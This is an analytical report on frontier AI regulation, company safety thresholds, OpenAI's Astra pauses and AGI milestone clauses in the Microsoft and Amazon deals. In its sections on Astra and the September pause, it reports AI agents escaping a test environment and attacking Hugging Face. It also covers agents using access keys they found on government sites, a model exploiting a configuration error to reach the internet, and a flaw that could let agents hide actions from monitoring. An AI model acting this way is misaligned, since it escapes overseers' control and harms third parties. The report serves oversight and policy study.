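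The second stage applies only to large frontier developers, which must each have a safety framework for their frontier models. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, and which safeguards it applies depending on the results. The statute sets no thresholds at this stage, but it requires each company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a promise that was voluntary in 2023 becomes a legal duty. California imposes the same duty, and OpenAI has already faced a complaint alleging a breach.

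The statute also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Harm that builds up through many small incidents doesn't count, even if the total exceeds these thresholds.

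Illinois also has a baseline. Information from a model doesn't count if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than another foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model already gives the same help.

### What the company-written thresholds leave open

Like the middle course that Transformer favored in 2024, this design requires companies to write commitments and keep them. It spares legislators from choosing tests that may be useless within a year. It was also the version that could pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks and found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept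 SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. California and New York dropped mandatory outside audits before their bills became law.

The drawback is that a company can change the standard the law holds it to. In Illinois, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the statute sets no minimum for the new version. A company whose model was about to reach one of its framework's thresholds could raise the threshold, explain why, and stay within the law. A competitor with stricter thresholds would have more to comply with and more ways to break the law, so the statute gives companies some reason to promise less.

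Illinois's audits help with only part of this. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the company, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the statute. That includes compliance with the company's own framework, but the statute doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are sensible. Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Companies face penalties of up to $1,000 a day for failing to file the state's required disclosure statement, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A year at that rate is $365,000, less than a thousandth of the minimum revenue for a large developer.

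Because of the revenue test, sales rather than new abilities trigger the strictest duties in these laws. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on investors' money and has $40 million in revenue. In Illinois it must publish a short report when it releases the model, covering matters such as languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't need a framework, a capability threshold or an auditor, even if the model could help a novice build a weapon. If its revenue then passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer at the start of 2029, and the audit duty begins 90 days later, even if the model hasn't changed.

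Illinois and California can change the numbers only by passing a new law. From 2029, an Illinois state agency must report to the legislature each year with "recommended updates to this Act, if any". California gives its Department of Technology a similar task from 2027, specifically for the definitions of frontier models and developers. In both states, the current numbers stay in place if the legislature does nothing. The EU's experience suggests that a number may go unchanged even when regulators have the power to change it quickly, though the Commission at least doesn't have to get a new bill passed.

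### A small dangerous model under the four laws

None of the three state laws would cover a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, largely on answers written by a bigger model, even if its developer discovered that it could coach a novice through making a known pathogen. The model is far below the 10^26 threshold, and it would be exempt even if the developer were one of the largest AI companies. The Illinois framework duty applies to a large developer's *frontier* models, so it does not cover a small model from the same company, however capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan made this criticism of SB 1047, and its successors have not fixed the problem.

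The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk might apply to the model. The Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, so the model's total might be higher than 4 × 10^24, though perhaps still below 10^25. Below that threshold, the Act would not presume that the model had high-impact capabilities, and the developer would have to notify the Commission only if it did have them. A model that was excellent at biology and mediocre at everything else might not qualify, because it might not match the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk, but only if somebody told the Commission what the model could do.

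If the same developer trained a very large model with no dangerous abilities, using 3 × 10^26 operations, all four laws would cover it, provided the developer met the revenue test in the state laws. This error is less harmful. The developer would have to test a harmless model and write reports about it, but its own framework would then require few safeguards. For large models, the laws therefore use compute as the filter that LawAI recommended. They have no equivalent for small models, apart from the Commission's power to designate them.

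One other provision depends on capability. Illinois requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer would therefore have to report a finding like OpenAI's pre-release finding about Astra in August 2026 to the state, but the law doesn't require the state agency to act on it.

### Federal proposals

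The US government has already reacted to a model's abilities without any trigger in place. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reported to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered requiring government review before release, CSIS reports, although it had spent the previous year opposing state AI laws. Its June executive order only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access. On 12 June the government also abruptly used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Companies could not have known beforehand which ability would prompt these measures. A published trigger is supposed to remove that uncertainty.

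Congress has several drafts that might replace this improvisation, some of which would override state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This time limit is a sunset, since the states would get their powers back unless Congress renewed the ban. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed in July, and Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described it as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A power to block particular models would go further than anything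 in the three state laws, because a public body would have to judge what a model can do.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to pass something before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane wants common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and shared ways to measure progress toward AI systems that improve themselves. He also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. The same day, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. It gave the recent jump in capabilities as its reason.

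Lehane proposes "capability-based" rules but sets no threshold and names nobody to decide when a model has reached one. He wants the rules to apply to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and not to start-ups or small developers. That is partly a test of the company, like the states' revenue test, and it would exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. A single national standard would also suit OpenAI, although OpenAI would be one of the few companies to bear the cost.

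Lehane's route to a federal law is "reverse federalism", in which states converge on common rules that Congress later adopts. That convergence is well under way. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), already considers the three state laws a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. If Congress copied these laws unchanged, it would adopt their 10^26 threshold, revenue test and company-written thresholds. A capability-based law in the stricter sense would need Congress, or an agency it chose, to define at least some of the dangerous abilities and the tests for them.

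## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds?

State laws now rely on thresholds that companies write for themselves, so it matters how those companies behave when a model reaches one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each faced this since 2025, and all three added safeguards before they had proof that the safeguards were needed. But Anthropic has since dropped its original promise to pause development, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework eleven days after disclosing that a model might have reached the framework's highest threshold.

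### The three frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI adds an ability to the list only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that people could not cause with older tools. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

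OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of ability. A model at High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a model at Critical creates an unprecedented one. For self-improvement, a model reaches High when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

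Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers similar dangers, though its 2026 versions give more weight to sabotage by the AI itself. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* "Critical Capability Levels", and it runs early-warning tests that should flag a model before it reaches one.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (rewritten February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
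|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Safeguards attached | At High, before release. At Critical, during development too | Existing protections stay, and stronger ones are mostly public goals | Security against theft, and a reviewed safety case before general release |
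| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal review councils |
| If rivals go ahead | OpenAI may lower its safeguards but must stay more protective than the rival | Anthropic promises delay mainly when it has a significant lead | Google's adoption may depend on whether others do the same (February 2025 version) |

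People inside the company make the final decision in all three. At OpenAI, company leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group. Above them, only the board can reverse a decision.

All three companies can relax their commitments if their competitors are less careful, but the clauses differ a lot. OpenAI's is the narrowest, requiring the company to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has gone ahead without comparable safeguards, which may be hard to do from outside. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, but that requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. Separately from this clause, OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. A careless rival could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without ever using the formal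 clause.

### Safeguards without proof

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the protections it had designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 had it.

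Under the new protections, separate AI filters checked conversations in real time and blocked help with weapons. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Weights are very large files, so a thief who can copy only a little at a time is more likely to get caught.

The decision is a good example of a rule-out standard in use, but it caused Anthropic fairly little disruption. The company had prepared the protections in advance, the filters affected a narrow range of requests, and the model went on sale the same day. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its policy no longer required protection against theft of the weights by sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to systems that handle them.

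OpenAI and Google took similar precautions in the summer of 2025. OpenAI announced in June that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and that it was strengthening safeguards. In July, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High without definite evidence that the agent had reached the threshold. Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August after the model reached an early-warning level for weapons knowledge. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, which led to a complaint that the company had skipped some required safeguards.

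In each of these cases the company could release the model once it had added the safeguards. None of them tested what a company would do if it could not build the safeguards in time.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy promised a pause if safeguards were late. The company had not publicly invoked this promise by February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy replaced it.

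The rewritten policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Many of the stricter measures are now in the second group. The policy still provides for delaying a model, but mainly if Anthropic believes both that it has a significant lead over other developers and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In place of the general promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals and regular reports on risk.

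Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development. It added that a company acting alone might not be able to achieve some of the higher safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The ambiguous test results of 2025 made the thresholds harder to apply, because a company that can't tell whether it has crossed one can't tell whether it has to stop.

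The first argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise knowing that it had competitors. By 2026 it had much more revenue to lose from a pause, and its models were much closer to the thresholds. In that sense the rewrite confirms Karnofsky's 2024 warning that companies would not keep voluntary promises under commercial pressure.

When OpenAI slowed down that August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the move a bit of a "script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two. Anthropic replied that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed.

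### Astra and the halt clause

OpenAI's clause on Critical cybersecurity ability is stricter than anything Anthropic kept. A model reaches the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

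It isn't clear how long such a halt should last. On a narrow reading, it ends once OpenAI writes down the standard. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so on a broader reading the safeguards have to work before development resumes. As of April 2025, OpenAI had described safeguards in detail only for the High threshold. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but had not done so when its Astra model came close.

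By then OpenAI had already stopped some of its work for another reason. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that AI agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an unreleased model that it has since deactivated. OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It had not been monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported from a briefing by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

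In response, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted them case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of the training for Astra.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra itself, and it slowed its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a wider list of what had stopped. The following record draws on that list and OpenAI's later accounts.

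| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From July, ending at different times for different work | The Hugging Face attack |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| Internal Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | The finding that Astra might be Critical |
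| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Higher safety requirements after both events |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | The same requirements |

OpenAI slowed its development of Astra but never halted all of it. The company continued smaller training runs and evaluations, Astra work that met the new controls, and its other research and products. It moved safety and alignment research into the more secure environments first. Forlini called this the first time that OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggested that it might be the first time any leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

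#### From "may" to "meets"

On 18 August, OpenAI's position was still that Astra *may* meet the Critical threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported it that way. Forlini wrote the same day that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI did not say publicly that Astra met the threshold until two weeks later.

The wording matters because the halt clause applies to a model that has reached Critical. OpenAI could argue that the clause did not strictly apply before 1 September and that everything it did in August was a precaution. Under the framework, OpenAI should still start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and treat models it forecasts will reach Critical "with extreme caution". But a full halt depends on a formal finding, and OpenAI decides when to make one.

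OpenAI gave its evidence on 1 September. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the score was hard to interpret because Astra might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

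Experts then tested Astra on well-protected software. It built a chain of attacks that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. Astra had already reached the top of the benchmark, making the benchmark nearly useless at this level, so the finding depended heavily on what the experts saw.

#### How OpenAI cleared the model for release

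In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The company had to deal with two dangers: people might use Astra for attacks, and Astra might act without permission.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests that used tricks to get past the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI relied on further filters and monitoring to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse. It also limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

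To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. It set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it couldn't solve a task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around one known incident, and it can't show how Astra would behave in situations that nobody thought to test.

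OpenAI promised to release the model "soon". It warned users that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Twenty-five days after the first warning, OpenAI decided that Astra was safe to release. It announced in one document that the model had reached the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, so the halt clause had no effect after the formal finding. OpenAI did the costly work while it was still unclear whether the model had reached the threshold, which is what a rule-out standard should achieve. But the company also controlled the order of events, and outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards were ready before the finding or OpenAI delayed the finding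 until they were.

### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training again within the month. On 25 September it disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. One group had used access keys it found to get data from the Department of Education, though it gathered only public information. Another had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Hours later the company paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to "hit pause" again.

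BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave a more specific cause a month later. In September a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI cut off internet access, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of about a week.

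Neither report mentions a capability threshold. OpenAI stopped because of something a model had done, and only then set the conditions for restarting. A capability trigger might not have helped, because even a model below Critical can do damage if it gets out, as Sol had already shown in July.

There is also reason to doubt that the safeguards worked as well as OpenAI believed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed flaws they had found earlier in the year in OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

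### Did the thresholds work, or do companies move them?

On the optimistic reading, the companies did roughly what they had promised. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted when they could not rule out danger, without waiting for proof. OpenAI did so even though this meant delaying its largest training run and adding monitoring that uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Because OpenAI had a written threshold, its safety staff could argue about whether Astra met a description the company had published over a year before, instead of having to persuade its leaders that the model deserved special treatment at all.

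The other reading is that companies keep their thresholds only until complying becomes burdensome. The best evidence is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It also fits that Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, just before it had to meet the standard.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to manipulate people on a large scale (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and promised to address it through its usage rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and argued that the need for society to act does not excuse the company from doing its part. Persuasion has since partly returned, under a heading for harmful manipulation in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company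 published that document in May 2026 to show how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. Legal requirements seem to have brought back a subject that OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary framework.

In July 2026 OpenAI also dissolved the team responsible for the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin. The company described the move as streamlining. Weeks later, a model reached the framework's highest threshold for the first time.

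The rewrite OpenAI announced on 18 August doesn't clearly fit either reading. Rewriting rules right after they take effect invites suspicion, but the practices OpenAI changed in August became stricter. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. This is also a rule-out standard, but it applies to what a model is doing instead of what it can do. It probably would have been more useful in July than any of the capability thresholds.

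OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release, but it doesn't appear to replace the written Preparedness Framework. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI had not released a rewritten version by early December. It will matter whether the new text keeps the duty to halt at Critical, and whether it says how good the safeguards must be before a halt can end. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" even at the High level.

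Thresholds have made companies add safeguards earlier than they otherwise might have, at least when the work took weeks and the company could then release the model. No company has yet given up a model, or even a few months of progress, because of a threshold, and Anthropic abandoned the promise that might have required it to do so. A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Pachocki's answer, he told reporters in August, is to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries".

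The state laws do little to hold a company to such a promise, since it can revise its own framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so it is unclear whether California could enforce every promise in it.

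## What happened to contracts that depended on AI progress?

A company can amend its own safety framework whenever it likes, but a contract has another party, who can object, sue or ask for something in return. OpenAI and Microsoft had a capability trigger in their contract for almost seven years and removed it in April 2026, before OpenAI had ever used it. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to pay OpenAI $35 billion if OpenAI reached a secret milestone, but it appears to have paid without waiting for the milestone.

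Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose some or all of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things as well as people can. Willison (2026) traced the clause's wording through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

| Version | Definition of AGI | Who could declare it | What OpenAI would gain | What Microsoft could do |
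|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None in the announcement | Apparently OpenAI alone | It could keep AGI out of the licence | Probably only go to court |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Apparently OpenAI alone | Microsoft's rights would end | Dispute the profit estimate |
| October 2025 | In the contract, but unpublished | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end | Rely on the panel, and keep a licence through 2032 |
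| April 2026 | None needed | Nobody | Nothing | Collect payments through 2030, up to a cap |

### From "pre-AGI" to $100 billion

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company, so it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. By limiting the deal to "pre-AGI" technologies, OpenAI could apparently license its early systems without also licensing AGI, which it had promised would benefit all of humanity.

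OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clear enough for a mission statement but would be very hard to apply in court. "Most" could refer to hours worked, wages paid or the number of occupations. A judge would have to decide whether physical work counts, and whether a system outperforms an accountant if it does better work at ten times the price. Reasonable answers could put the arrival of AGI years apart, and as Willison points out, a contract that depends on the date needs a more concrete definition.

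The next version set a profit threshold. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This suited Microsoft, since its rights would last until OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were due. But profit, like revenue, is a poor proxy for ability, since a very capable system could fail the test if competitors kept prices low. OpenAI was still losing money in August 2026, the month it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. The test was also less exact than it looked, because it depended on what systems were *able* to earn. Somebody would have had to forecast profits, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have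 had reasons to skew the forecast in opposite directions.

### A panel to check the declaration

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement as part of OpenAI's restructuring, which left Microsoft with about 27 percent of OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel "will now" verify any declaration of AGI, which implies that nobody outside OpenAI had to verify one before.

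The panel protected Microsoft against a false trigger. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, because a verified declaration would end its revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would no longer be the only place where other companies' software could connect to OpenAI's models.

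The announcement did not say who would choose the experts, how long they would have or what evidence they would look at. In February 2026 the companies said their "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, but they did not publish it. An expert panel is more neutral than the companies, but without a usable definition it has little basis for a decision.

The 2025 agreement also made the panel's finding less important. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The agreement therefore no longer followed the 2019 idea of keeping AGI out of the licence. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The other terms that still depended on the panel mostly concerned money and exclusivity.

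Another part of the agreement used compute as a more measurable proxy for capability. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as much larger than the systems behind the leading models of the time. Compute is only a loose guide to ability, but two companies that both train models can at least check how many operations a training run used.

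### Why they settled on dates and a cap

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced most of these terms with dates. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft one through 2030, at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge, a technology news site, drew the same conclusion.

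Two months earlier, the companies had said that the definition and process were unchanged. GeekWire reported that on the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." OpenAI apparently no longer wanted such clauses, though it was still bound by one.

Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). That figure includes the revenue share as well as other business, such as cloud services. Suppose, for illustration, that the revenue share came to $6 billion a year. The panel's few experts would have had to answer yes or no to whether AGI had been reached, a question on which experts disagree. If they had verified AGI at the end of 2027, Microsoft would have lost $18 billion in payments through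 2030. Its 27 percent stake in OpenAI would have offset some of that loss, because OpenAI would have kept the money, but Microsoft would still have been about $13 billion worse off.

OpenAI also faced a risk, because the revenue share had no published end date other than the verification of AGI. If the panel kept refusing to verify it, OpenAI might have gone on paying indefinitely.

The new terms remove both risks. Microsoft knows that no declaration can cut off its income before the end of 2030, and OpenAI knows when its payments end and the most it can owe. The cap also partly replaces the old clause. If AI becomes as valuable as the term AGI suggests, OpenAI's revenue should be enormous and its payments should reach the cap early. With a hypothetical 20 percent share and $40 billion cap, OpenAI would stop paying after $200 billion in sales, a total accountants can verify, whether or not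 anyone thought its systems were generally intelligent.

The trigger was probably easier to agree on in 2019 because AGI seemed far away. Two parties who disagree about when something will happen can both be happy with a contract that depends on it, much as Karnofsky argued that optimists and pessimists about AI could sign the same if-then commitment. But this also gives them little reason to define the trigger precisely at the start. By the time the definition matters, each side can see which interpretation would favour it, and they have to negotiate with billions of dollars at stake.

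The AGI clause wasn't the only reason to renegotiate, and it is hard to say how much it mattered. Microsoft had begun to feel "boxed in" and wanted to pursue superintelligence on its own, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026). OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud companies, above all Amazon. Microsoft had considered legal action over OpenAI's Amazon deal, the Financial Times reported, and the April terms removed that obstacle. Each company gave up something it could price, and pricing would have been harder if the contract had still contained an unresolved question about AGI.

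### Amazon's $35 billion

On 27 February 2026, Amazon signed a deal with OpenAI to invest $15 billion at the end of March and committed to another $35 billion. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing for investors, sets out the conditions for the second investment. Amazon could buy the shares whenever it chose, but had to buy all the remaining ones once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed on a US stock market. The commitment would lapse if none of this had happened by the end of 2028.

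That last date would end the obligation, whereas a backstop date in a law would start it. A party that owes money under such a clause therefore has a reason to prolong any dispute. This contract limited the benefit of stalling, because the deadline would not release either side from liability for an earlier wilful and material breach.

Amazon's contract, *Equity Commitment* (2026), required OpenAI to notify Amazon in writing within two business days of reaching the milestone, and Amazon then had five business days to buy the shares. A late notice would only have delayed the payment by the same number of days. OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief also had to certify that the company had kept its promises and that its main statements to Amazon were still accurate. If either side refused to perform, the other could ask a Delaware court to order it to do so, without a jury. Damages could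 not normally exceed the unpaid part of the $35 billion.

Like the AGI clause, this arrangement let the party that would gain make the first move. The conditions, the court and presumably a precise definition protected Amazon. In the public copy, Amazon blacked out the definition and a set of "specified events" that could delay the payment. The published text doesn't mention an expert panel.

Nobody outside the deal has confirmed what the milestone was. Two days before the signing, while the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that it might be AGI. Sharma relayed the report for Reuters in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, but Reuters could not verify it. GeekWire took Altman's remark about new deals as a sign that AGI was not involved. That doesn't quite follow, because Altman was talking about deals that stop at AGI, while Amazon's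 milestone would have started a payment.

Amazon had paid OpenAI the full $35 billion by the start of August. It invested $13.7 billion between April and June and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites Amazon's quarterly filing of 31 July. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

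Amazon most likely chose to buy its remaining OpenAI shares. A milestone notice would have required it to buy *all* of them within days, but it bought them in at least two parts, as the contract let it do at its own discretion. The split doesn't prove this, because the contract also allowed a partial purchase if the law temporarily blocked the rest. The better evidence is a Financial Times report that neither condition had been met and that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated with Microsoft. 张 summarised the report in Chinese in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. If the report is right, a change in another contract led Amazon to pay, and AI progress was not a direct cause.

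The milestone may still have been useful to OpenAI, because it required Amazon to pay if OpenAI reached it, even if Amazon had lost interest by then. But Amazon could also pay early, so nobody had to prove in public that OpenAI had reached the milestone, and the deal doesn't show whether the definition would have held up in a dispute.

Amazon's agreement with Anthropic releases money in stages instead. Amazon (2026) reported to investors that in April 2026 it agreed to make up to $20 billion available to Anthropic. The amount starts at zero and increases each time Amazon reaches a milestone in delivering computing capacity, and Anthropic can choose whether to draw on it. A dispute over one delivery would delay only that portion. The milestones are also fairly easy to check, since capacity is either running or not. The drawback of copying this in AI policy is that the milestones measure how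 much hardware Amazon has supplied, not what the resulting models can do.

### Who gains from a declaration

OpenAI had opposite incentives under these contracts and under its safety framework. Declaring AGI would have saved it money, and a notice to Amazon would have brought in up to $35 billion. Finding that Astra had reached the Critical threshold could have halted development. A company that certifies its own models therefore has reason to declare early when a declaration benefits it financially and late when a declaration could halt development, and a vague definition gives it room to do either.

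Microsoft had billions at stake, so it responded to this problem by obtaining an outside check on any OpenAI declaration of AGI, then a licence that would survive AGI, and finally terms that didn't depend on a declaration. Unlike Microsoft, the people who would be harmed by a late declaration under a safety framework didn't negotiate the thresholds and usually can't enforce them, although the state laws now give regulators some power to do so.

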